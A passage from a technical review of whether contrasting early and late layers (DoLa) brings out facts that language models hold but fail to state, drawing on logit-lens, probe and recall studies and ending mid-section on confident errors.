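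Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar order in four models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. They used the tuned lens and prompts with four worked examples. The valid options reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the models chose between them in the second half. A swap experiment, which needs no lens, confirmed this. When they inserted a hidden state from a film-review prompt into a run on a multiple-choice question, the model still answered with a letter if they inserted it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they inserted it at a late one.

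This agrees with the 2025 retest of DoLa, in which right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer. They separate after that, often in very late layers. On film reviews, Pythia's top-ranked option was "positive" on average until the last layer.

With a fixed preference of that kind, contrast can improve accuracy without bringing out any fact. Suppose an early layer gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.4 for every review. Contrast then only raises the threshold for choosing "positive" from 0.5 to 0.6 in the final layer. A review to which the final layer gives "positive" 0.55 changes to "negative". This raises accuracy if the model predicts "positive" too often and lowers it otherwise.

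### Early guesses of common words

Gupta and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and grouped each layer's top-ranked tokens by frequency. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia. They made up more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, compared with about a third at the final layer. Later layers replaced almost 80 per cent of these early choices. Gupta and colleagues call the early choices statistical guesses, because a common word is most likely to be right when the model has little information about the sentence.

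They compared the layers at which different kinds of token first reach the top. The table gives rough averages for two 32-layer models.

| Token the model goes on to produce | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | near 20 | near 20 |
| One-token answer to a factual prompt | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

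Chuang and colleagues observed that function words settle early and factual answers settle late, and both observations hold up well here. But ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives also settle late, at about the same depth as one-token facts. This comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures come from different texts. Still, content words in general seem to settle late, so settling late is a poor sign that a word is a recalled fact.

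The tokens of a longer answer also settle at different layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Once the model has written "New", it needs fewer layers to predict "York". The model therefore mostly chooses between two names at the first token, and layer contrast helps little with the rest of the name.

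All of these early guesses come from the tuned lens. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found almost the opposite: rare tokens dominated the top ranks in early layers, and common tokens had far too little probability. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. The frequency formula from Liu and colleagues implies that contrast penalises common words when the early layer favours them. But DoLa uses the logit lens, and if that lens undervalues common words in a low layer, dividing by its probabilities will favour them instead. Which words contrast favours probably depends on the layer, since the logit lens becomes more accurate in higher layers.

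Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens had its own bias towards common words. They retrained it on Pythia 6.9B with the influence of the word "the" cut a thousandfold, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers. This is reasonable evidence that the training procedure does not cause the pattern, but it doesn't quite show that the network makes guesses. The tuned lens learns to match the final prediction as well as it can from each state. If a state contains little information about the next word, the best match is a list of common words, whether or not any later layer uses that list.

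Most of these measurements cover correct answers, but Gupta and colleagues also examined wrong ones in an appendix. They used a Gemini model to pick out replies that were false but factual in form, such as New York for the capital of the United States, and to mark where the false answer ended. The first token of a multi-token answer needed more layers than a one-token answer when the answer was correct, but not when it was false. They suggest that the network needs less computation to begin a false answer.

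If that is right, it supports the retrieval view, under which plausible wrong answers should be available at earlier layers than right ones. But the right and wrong answers being compared come from different questions, and models more often get harder questions wrong. When a model answered wrongly, Gupta and colleagues tracked only the rank of the answer it gave, so it is unknown how the right answer ranked on the same question and whether it was rising through the layers.

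### When an earlier layer is more accurate than the last

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found cases in which the late layers made the answer worse. They gave 11 models text-classification tasks, such as deciding the sentiment of a sentence, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts, a consistent rule gave every example the wrong label, and the models tended to follow that rule. Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer to see where this began.

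Up to a certain depth, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. Beyond it, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this change came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets, in per cent, for the whole model and for the model with its late layers removed.

| Model | False labels, whole model | False labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
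|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so among these three averages only GPT-J's 10-point gain is clearly more than chance. The pattern was still consistent across the other models. Llama 2 7B did better at layer 19 than at its final layer on all 14 datasets with false labels.

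Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to five attention heads in GPT-J's later layers, which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make those labels more likely. Removing these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by 38.9 per cent on average and hardly changed accuracy with correct examples. In one task, the researchers also replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Stopping early then gave no better than random accuracy, so the early layers seem to have been relying on the meaning of the label words.

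One study started from the conjecture that a model given false examples "knows" the right answer but says the wrong one. The retrieval view makes a similar claim about ordinary errors, but the remedy here is the opposite of layer contrast, because the right label is ahead in the middle of the network and loses ground in the late layers. Dividing the final prediction by the one from layer 16 would push GPT-J further towards the false label. This follows from DoLa's formula but is untested, since the study did not run DoLa.

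Recent work still follows *Overthinking*. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that a model that could stop at an intermediate layer outperformed the full model on misleading prompts in most of the datasets tested, and that some settings reduced accuracy only slightly on helpful prompts.

In factual recall too, a model can promote the right answer at an earlier layer than a wrong one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, wrote prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the capital, for instance claiming that Poland's capital is London. They measured how much each attention head raised the score of the memorised answer, Warsaw, relative to London. In Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers, the head that most promoted the memorised city was in layer 15, and the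 head they singled out for promoting the city in the prompt was in layer 19. When they reversed the layer-15 head's contribution, the model answered with the city in the prompt 88 per cent of the time and with the memorised city 4 per cent of the time.

If the early layer lies between these two heads, contrast would count London's rise and miss much of Warsaw's. If it lies below both, contrast would count both rises, and the outcome would depend on their sizes. One could also argue that the prompt calls for London, and Yu and colleagues allow for this by describing the task as ambiguous.

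Both experiments plant a falsehood in the prompt, and most factual questions don't contain one, so a defender of DoLa can fairly object that the results don't show how often late layers harm ordinary answers. They do rule out the general claim that late layers move predictions towards the truth.

### Recall and amplification

The original premise of the retrieval view might still hold if some late layers recall facts from their own weights. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied a closely related question using requests with several right answers, such as three cities in a given country. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on cities, songs and films, and kept only the cases in which all three answers were correct. For Llama, that was 73 per cent of countries but only 15 per cent of actors.

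Applying the output step to what each module adds at the last token showed that attention in the middle layers mainly brought over the subject, such as the name of the country. From the middle to the late layers, feed-forward networks raised the scores of all the right answers at once, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28, both attention and feed-forward networks lowered the scores of the earlier answers, so a new one scored highest.

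This seems to support late recall, because the feed-forward networks that raise the answers sit well above the early layers that Choe and colleagues identified. In the three-step account, attention instead brings the answer itself to the last token. Attention did raise the answers somewhat on the country questions, but it hardly did on the song and film questions.

Yan and Jia do not draw that conclusion, and say in their limitations that it is "difficult to disentangle" where a model recalls knowledge from its parameters and where it amplifies knowledge it has already recalled. A model may store the same fact in several places, so that recall and amplification alternate through the layers. If so, an answer's rising score at layer 26 could come from a fact stored in layer 26, or from layer 26 strengthening a weak signal that layer 12 added to the running state.

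The retrieval view is compatible with amplification, provided that the network amplifies right answers more than wrong ones. The late-preference view requires only that the late layers amplify whatever is there. Knowing where a fact is stored, or at which layer correct answers become readable, would not settle which view is right.

### The change in the odds

What would separate the two views is a comparison on the questions a model gets wrong. Let $r$ be the right answer and $w$ the wrong one that the model writes, taking the first token at which they differ. At any layer, the odds of right against wrong are the probability of $r$ divided by the probability of $w$. The change in the logarithm of these odds between the early layer $M$ and the final layer $N$ is

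$$\Delta = \log\frac{q_N(r)}{q_N(w)} - \log\frac{q_M(r)}{q_M(w)}$$

Rearranging the terms gives $\mathcal{F}(r) - \mathcal{F}(w)$, the difference between the two DoLa scores. When $\Delta$ is positive and $r$ passes the plausibility threshold, contrast ranks the right answer above the wrong one.

A positive $\Delta$ supports the retrieval view only if the right answer gains more than other wrong answers do in the same position. In the version of the Seattle example with Tacoma, the odds of Tacoma against Seattle rise by a factor of 10.8, twice as much as Olympia's.

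A simple comparison of $\Delta$ between the questions a model gets right and those it gets wrong also has a selection bias. The questions it gets wrong are those with low final odds, so selecting them pulls $\Delta$ down even if the late layers move answers at random. Selecting the questions it gets right pushes $\Delta$ up. The late layers would therefore appear to cause both the errors and the correct answers.

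A matched comparison avoids this. For each error, take the right answer $r$ and another wrong answer $r'$ of the same kind, to which the final layer gives the same probability. Suppose Seattle wins with 0.6, while Olympia and Tacoma both have 0.1. The final probabilities cancel, and the difference between the two scores depends only on the early layer:

$$\mathcal{F}(r) - \mathcal{F}(r') = \log\frac{q_M(r')}{q_M(r)}$$

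When the final layer gives Olympia and Tacoma the same probability as Washington's capital, contrasting the layers ranks Olympia higher only if the early layer gave it a lower probability than Tacoma. If contrast brings out facts the model holds, then among answers that end up equally probable, the right one should usually have had the lower early probability, particularly on questions where an independent check finds that the model holds the answer. If contrast merely favours words that rise late, the right answer should have had the lower early probability about half the time.

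None of these layer studies made this comparison. Yu and colleagues and Halawi and colleagues both compared true and false answers, but they measured single heads on prompts that contained falsehoods. On a toy task, Halawi and colleagues found five heads that raised the false label's score by 6.5 logits more than the true label's. Yan and Jia leave errors to future work. *The Alignment Paradox* comes closer, reporting that in confident errors the wrong answer's lead grows in the late layers, though selecting cases by their final outcome would produce some of that growth.

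The measurement needs no new tools, since DoLa already computes both sets of probabilities for every token. It would have to cover the layers that DoLa selects, and it would be worth repeating with the tuned lens to reduce the effect of the logit lens's bias.

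## Whether the model holds the right answer when it states a wrong one

If contrasting layers works by bringing out facts the model holds, it would correct only errors where the model holds the right answer but writes a wrong one. It would therefore help little if most errors concern facts the model never learned. Researchers look for held answers by rewording the question, sampling many answers or training a probe. The standard for holding a fact differs between these methods, and contrast may still fail to bring out a fact that meets one of them.

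### Asking for the same fact in other words

If a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, its weights probably contain the fact and the second wording failed to elicit it. Jiang, Qi and colleagues used this idea in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024). They wrote up to four wordings for each type of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's native language, and gave more than 30,000 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat. They then paired prompts that asked for the same fact but got different results. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

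In each pair, they followed three tokens through the layers: the right answer on the prompt that succeeded, and both the right answer and the wrong output on the prompt that failed. For each type of fact, they used the logit lens to find the layer at which each token most often ranked first, or in the top five. The table shows the percentage of times it did so at that layer, averaged over the types of fact.

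| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, prompt that succeeded | 78 | 93 |
| Right answer, prompt that failed | 31 | 57 |
| Wrong output, prompt that failed | 68 | 93 |

When the model succeeded, the right answer's probability usually rose steeply at around layer 20 of 32 and stayed high. When it failed, that probability mostly stayed low throughout, so there was little for any decoding method to use. But in some failures, the right answer's probability rose at around layer 20 almost as far as in successes, and then later layers suppressed it. Jiang and colleagues found that in failures, feed-forward networks near the top of the model lowered the right answer's score and raised the wrong one's.

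With the tuned lens, the wrong output was already present in early layers, as the retrieval view predicts, but with the logit lens, which DoLa uses, it became readable only in the last two layers. The invented numbers below show how the choice of lens could decide the outcome.

| Token | Layer 16, logit lens | Layer 16, tuned lens | Final layer | Growth, logit lens | Growth, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
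| Right answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 600 | 4 |

Both tokens clear the plausibility threshold of 0.06. With the tuned lens, contrast would correct the error, but with the logit lens it would make the model more certain of the wrong answer. The published curves are averages, so individual errors may behave differently. In a sample of about 200 errors, the model named a wrong entity in roughly half. In the rest there was no rival answer, because the model said it was unsure or wrote something irrelevant.

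Jiang and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gets it right in at least one wording. This test is lenient, so some of the "known" facts are probably lucky guesses. For example, a model could guess a person's native language from their surname.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a stricter test to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about the missing detail. The model passed if, in eight attempts at either task, more than half of its gradable answers were correct. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played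 its first gig, and in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to pass all four.

The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they didn't write out any reasoning first. Some of those failures were facts that a model could recall in one direction only, so it wouldn't necessarily get a quarter to a third of ordinary questions wrong. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited ones, but it recalled 63 per cent of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85 per cent from the most-visited.

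This is good evidence that many errors involve facts the weights contain. Smaller models, which are closer to those researchers use for layer contrast, had stored fewer of the facts. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the one with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85 per cent of the facts, and the one with 27 billion had failed to store 23 per cent.

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, rewording alone made no significant difference to scores over the whole set of facts. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Jiang and colleagues' result, because one wording can still fail on a fact where another succeeds, as long as the opposite happens about as often.

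Evidence from other prompts shows only that the weights contain the fact, whereas layer contrast works with the states the model computed for the prompt it was given. A model that can say that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk may never bring up "Oasis" when asked about the Boardwalk. Contrast can only rerank the tokens the model scored for the question about the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues found that when models designed to reason at length did so before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. But reasoning adds text to the context, so the model computes new states, which contrast doesn't do.

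### Facts never retrieved and answers never extracted

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked at where recall fails inside the model. Building on Geva and colleagues' account of recall, they distinguish enrichment errors, where the model fails to add facts to the subject's vector, from extraction errors, where later attention fails to pick out the answer.

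They gave about 80,000 factual prompts to three models. For each error, they applied the logit lens to what each feed-forward network added at the subject's last token. They classed the error as an extraction error if the right answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in any layer, and as an enrichment error otherwise.

| Model | Enrichment errors (%) | Extraction errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
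| Llama 2 7B Chat | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-J | 67.3 | 32.7 |

Contrasting layers can bring out the right answer only after an extraction error, when the model holds that answer but fails to state it. After an enrichment error, the model has little information about the right answer at any layer, so contrast could only favour some other token that rises late.

Differences between the two groups support the division. In extraction errors, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, as Washington State presumably is with Seattle. Extraction errors were also easier to reverse. Adding random noise to the subject's vectors made the model prefer the right answer about 55 per cent of the time for extraction errors and 14 per cent for enrichment errors. Yu, Cao and colleagues traced enrichment errors mainly to feed-forward networks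 in low layers and extraction errors to attention in high layers.

Even so, the shares of extraction errors are probably too high. The right answer only had to be in the top 1 per cent of Llama 2's vocabulary, or 320 tokens, in at least one of 32 layers. If each layer ranked tokens at random and independently, any given token would pass this test 28 per cent of the time. A city name could also pass because the subject is a place, even if the model hadn't retrieved that particular city. The test also uses the subject's vector, while contrasting layers uses the vector at the last token of the prompt, which the answer may not have reached.

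Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran DoLa with its default settings. They tested it separately on questions that a model had got wrong and questions it had got right, which few studies have done. For the wrong ones, they measured accuracy on a paraphrase of the question. The table gives results on Natural Questions, in per cent, alongside those from putting five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Errors corrected, DoLa | Errors corrected, five examples | Right answers lost, DoLa | Right answers lost, five examples |
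|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 27.0 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 8.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23.8 | 22.6 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-J | 16.8 | 13.8 | 28.3 | 25.1 |

DoLa corrected the fewest errors on GPT-J, the model with the most enrichment errors, as the retrieval view would predict. But five examples also helped GPT-J the least, so its errors may have been harder to fix by any method. Some of the corrections must also come from the paraphrase, since a new wording can produce the right answer on its own. With DoLa, all three models lost a larger share of their right answers than the share of wrong answers they corrected.

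DoLa did better on TruthfulQA, where it corrected 38 to 47 per cent of errors and lost 10 to 19 per cent of right answers. Yu, Cao and colleagues attribute its weaker results on Natural Questions to the models' lack of knowledge about the subjects. That explains why it corrected so few errors but not why it lost so many right answers. The losses are surprisingly large, given that the *PruneCD* team found DoLa changed newer models' scores on the same benchmark by at most 0.4 points. Equal gains and losses could cancel out in the score, and the two teams also used different models and prompts.

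### Sampling many answers

Sampling many answers according to the model's probabilities shows what it might have said besides its top answer. An answer with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so an answer with a probability of 0.03 has about a 60 per cent chance of appearing in 30 samples.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by how the answers varied. On some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one occasionally or never. On others, a right and a wrong answer each appeared at least five times and about equally often, or the model gave more than ten different answers.

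A model that names a different city each time it is asked will sometimes name the right one by luck, so a right answer in a sample doesn't prove that the model holds it.

Sampling has an advantage over the other methods here because it measures roughly the same thing as the plausibility threshold. Where a right and a wrong answer compete about equally, the right one has at least half the wrong one's probability in the sample, and the threshold requires only a tenth, so contrast could choose it. Where the model gives one wrong answer in at least 15 of 30 samples and the right one only once, the right answer is at most a fifteenth as frequent and probably falls below the threshold. These are probabilities of whole answers, however, and an answer's first token can be more probable than the whole answer because several answers may begin with the same token.

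### Training a probe to rank the answers

Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using the model's states at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. They then used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some types of error, mostly those in which the model showed no preference for the right answer. It made little difference when the model was already mostly right. They took this to suggest that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. They named DoLa as promising work on the problem.

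Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a formal measurement of hidden knowledge. For a question $q$, take every pair of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. Given some method $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

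where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds. The model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states scores higher than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

The researchers asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married or who made, published or wrote something. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it had not appeared. The internal method was a linear probe trained on separate questions. The output methods included the probability of the answer and the probability that the model would write "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

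The probe scored higher than the best output method for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40 per cent, and was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. These are relative gaps, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 per cent.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

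On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

### Objections to probes

A probe can succeed without reading a fact the model failed to state. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

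The model's output separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's result is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge. The model's logit for YES minus its logit for NO, which Villuri and colleagues call the margin, scored 0.89. The margin was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones but always above zero, so the model always answered YES. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without any access to the internal states. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01.

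Fedzechkina and colleagues likewise found that, in models that read images as well as text, the final logits contain much more information than the answer. When they asked the models whether a picture contained a blue sphere, a probe on the highest logits could also predict the sphere's size and material.

Villuri and colleagues then had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to the usual test of hidden knowledge. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to spot from the text alone.

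The threshold objection does not apply directly to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they measured how well each method ranks answers to the same question, and moving a cut-off does not change a ranking. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic logic problems, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found a small remainder that the margin did not explain. On the 82 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe gave the right verdict 63 per cent of the time. So some hidden knowledge remains after these checks, but a probe's score alone is not enough to show it.

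Probes are also limited by what they have learned to detect. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one task often did no better on another than a method that uses only the output logits, although they transferred better between tests of factual recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a memorised falsehood could look much like a fact in those states.

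### How much of this contrast could reach

A probe and layer contrast use different information. Let $s_N$ and $s_M$ be the final and early states at the last token of the prompt, after layer normalisation, and let $u$ be the column of the output matrix for the right token minus the column for the wrong one. The difference between their DoLa scores is then

$$\mathcal{F}(r) - \mathcal{F}(w) = u \cdot (s_N - s_M)$$

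Contrasting layers measures only the change along $u$, a direction the output matrix fixes in advance, whereas a probe can learn to use any direction. If the model stores the right answer in a direction orthogonal to $u$, the answer won't show up in either layer's prediction or in their ratio.

The probes in both hidden-knowledge studies also had an easier task than layer contrast. They read the model's states after the candidate answer was already in the text, so they tested whether the model could recognise "Volvo Buses", whereas contrast has to choose the word before it appears. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference in behaviour. Reverse-direction questions were harder for most models to answer unaided, but no harder when the right answer was among several options.

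Even when the output probabilities reflect the right answer, DoLa's plausibility threshold may exclude it. In the Volvo example, the threshold is a tenth of 0.761, or about 0.076, and "Volvo" has a probability of 0.012. Unless the first token of "Volvo" is several times more probable than the whole answer, DoLa cannot choose it, however much its probability rose across the layers. The same limit applies to the logic problems. At the best cut-off of 2.9, YES is about 19 times as probable as NO, but DoLa can consider NO only when YES is at most ten times as probable. It would therefore leave many invalid conclusions marked YES.

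Nobody seems to have counted how often the right token is above the threshold when a model gives a wrong answer, but Gekhman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. They compared several ways of choosing one of the 1,000 sampled answers. The table gives average accuracy over the three models.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3 |
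| Probe's favourite among the sampled answers | 23.7 |
| Probe's favourite, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0 |
| Any right answer among the samples counts | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 10.8 points when the right answer was always available, but by 2.5 points when only the sampled answers were. About three-quarters of the net gain therefore depended on answers that the model had not produced in 1,000 attempts. This figure is rough because the probe also got some questions wrong that greedy decoding had got right.

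Contrast could correct only part of the remaining quarter. The probe can choose an answer that appears once in 1,000 samples, but if the top answer has a probability of 0.5, the threshold excludes any answer below 0.05, or about 50 appearances. The right token must also have gained on the wrong one between the two layers. Greedy decoding got only a fifth of these hard questions right, and the correctable share may be larger on easier ones, where right and wrong answers more often have similar probabilities.

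The last row of the table shows that the samples included the right answer on 44.3 per cent of questions, more than twice as often as greedy decoding found it. Contrast might therefore recover some answers that greedy decoding misses. But the probe could not pick out most of these answers, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing. If contrast chose them, it would raise the score without showing that the model had held the fact.

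A better choice of layers also wouldn't help when the fact arrives too late for the model to use it. *Before the Word* (2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, where the model must first work out an unstated name and then recall something about it. The model resolved the name in early layers and did the second step late. When the researchers copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, it corrected up to 66 per cent of its wrong answers. The model had the information but needed more layers to use it. Contrasting layers adds no computation, so it can only compare predictions the model has already made.

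A lower threshold would make more right answers eligible. At 0.015 instead of 0.1, "Volvo" would qualify in the bus example, but so would every other token with a probability above about 0.011. Contrast would then have to pick out the right one solely by how much each token's probability grew between layers.

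## Confident errors that contrast leaves in place or creates

The plausibility threshold excludes many right answers because the model gives the wrong one much more probability. If the wrong answer is probable enough, the threshold excludes every other token, so contrast cannot change the model's choice.

### The limit at 0.909

Suppose the final layer gives its top token a probability of $p$. All the other tokens share the remaining $1-p$, so no single token can have more than that. Since a token needs a probability of at least $\alpha p$ to stay in the running, a rival can pass only if

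$$1-p \ge \alpha p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \le \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at its usual value of 0.1, a top token with a probability above 1/1.1, or about 0.909, is the only token left after filtering, so softmax gives it a probability of 1. DoLa then chooses the same token as greedy decoding, whether or not it is correct and whatever the early layer predicted.

The same reasoning limits the number of rivals when the top token's probability $p$ is below 0.909. Each rival needs a probability of at least $\alpha p$ to pass the filter, and all the rivals together have only $1-p$, so at most $(1-p)/(\alpha p)$ of them can pass.

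| Top token's probability | Most rivals that can pass |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.91 or more | 0 |

The actual number is usually smaller, because the leftover probability is spread over many tokens.

Chuang and colleagues intended the threshold to have this effect on easy tokens such as "the". But the rule uses only the final probabilities, so it also protects a wrong name with probability 0.95. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 would raise the limit to about 0.990, but would also admit tokens up to a hundred times less probable than the most probable token, and their growth factors are the least reliable.

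So whenever DoLa changes an answer, the model's most probable token at that point had a probability of 0.909 or less. One of Chuang and colleagues' additional examples asks for the spiciest part of a chilli pepper. With normal decoding, LLaMA-33B made the popular mistake of saying the seeds. With DoLa, it correctly named the placenta and the pith. DoLa could make this correction only because no token had a probability above 0.909 where the two answers diverged.

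### Unlikely tokens that become confident answers

Below the limit, contrast can give an answer a much higher probability than the model did. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.40 at the early layer and 0.80 at the final one, while a wrong token rises from 0.001 to 0.09, just above the threshold of 0.08. The wrong token grows by a factor of 90 and the right token by a factor of 2, so contrast gives the wrong token a probability of 90/92, or about 0.98. Tacoma reached 0.63 in the same way in the earlier example.

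The threshold can also create false certainty without changing the answer. If the top token has a probability of 0.30 and every other token has less than 0.03, DoLa gives the top token a probability of 1.00. Anyone who uses DoLa's probabilities to decide which answers need checking would miss such low-confidence answers, so the final layer's probabilities are a better guide.

Chuang and colleagues give an example where DoLa turned a refusal into an error. Asked about the effects of red shoes, LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" with normal decoding. With DoLa, it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide because people notice them easily. The GPT-3 judge rated this claim untruthful, and Chuang and colleagues also call it incorrect, though it isn't absurd, since bright shoes are easy to see.

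The two replies differ from the first word, so "Red" must have been at least a tenth as likely as the model's most likely first token. Chuang and colleagues don't give the probabilities, so we can't tell how much less likely it was. DoLa's repetition penalty may also have made the refusal less likely. Either way, it is hard to see what stored fact the second reply could be bringing out.

LLaMA-33B's truthfulness rating fell with DoLa by the equivalent of about 50 more untruthful answers on the 817 questions.

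### Certain errors on facts the model can state

The threshold matters more when a model is confident in an error that contrast could correct, which excludes falsehoods the model has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can state the right one.

They first asked Mistral, Llama and Gemma models questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with three worked examples each time. They kept a question only if the model gave the exact right answer six times, once with greedy decoding and five times when sampling. They then asked each remaining question again after a short introduction and a single worked example. In one version, the introduction came from a child who wanted help with a school project. In the other, it described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard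 test that Bob only needed to pass. If the model now answered wrongly, it had made an error on a fact it could state in other circumstances.

The study measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second-ranked token, and the variety of meanings among sampled answers. For each measure, it used the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors were on the certain side of the cut-off.

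The probabilities themselves matter more for DoLa. With the child's introduction, about 20 per cent of base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20 per cent had a probability of 0.9 or more. At its usual threshold, DoLa could change almost none of that last group at the first token. On the retrieval view, contrast should correct these errors, since the model can state the fact but has stated something else.

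The introductions may have changed the task. A model continuing a story about Bob, who only needs to pass, might reasonably write a mediocre student's answer. The child's introduction is less open to this objection, although it too could lead a model to imitate a less knowledgeable speaker. Simhi and colleagues found that the certain errors under the two introductions overlapped more than chance would predict. For instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, about 36 per cent of the questions in either group were in both, compared with 8 per cent for random groups of errors of the same size. So the certain errors are not just noise, though both introductions could still be producing them in the same way.

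The study tested methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain. As expected, these missed many of the errors the model made with certainty. The study did not test layer contrast, so it is unknown whether contrast would correct the errors to which the model gave a probability below 0.909.

### How training multiplies confident errors

*The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint of September 2026, is the most detailed study of confident errors that includes layer contrast. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 22,267 questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The researchers used greedy decoding and measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if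 this mean was 0.95 or more.

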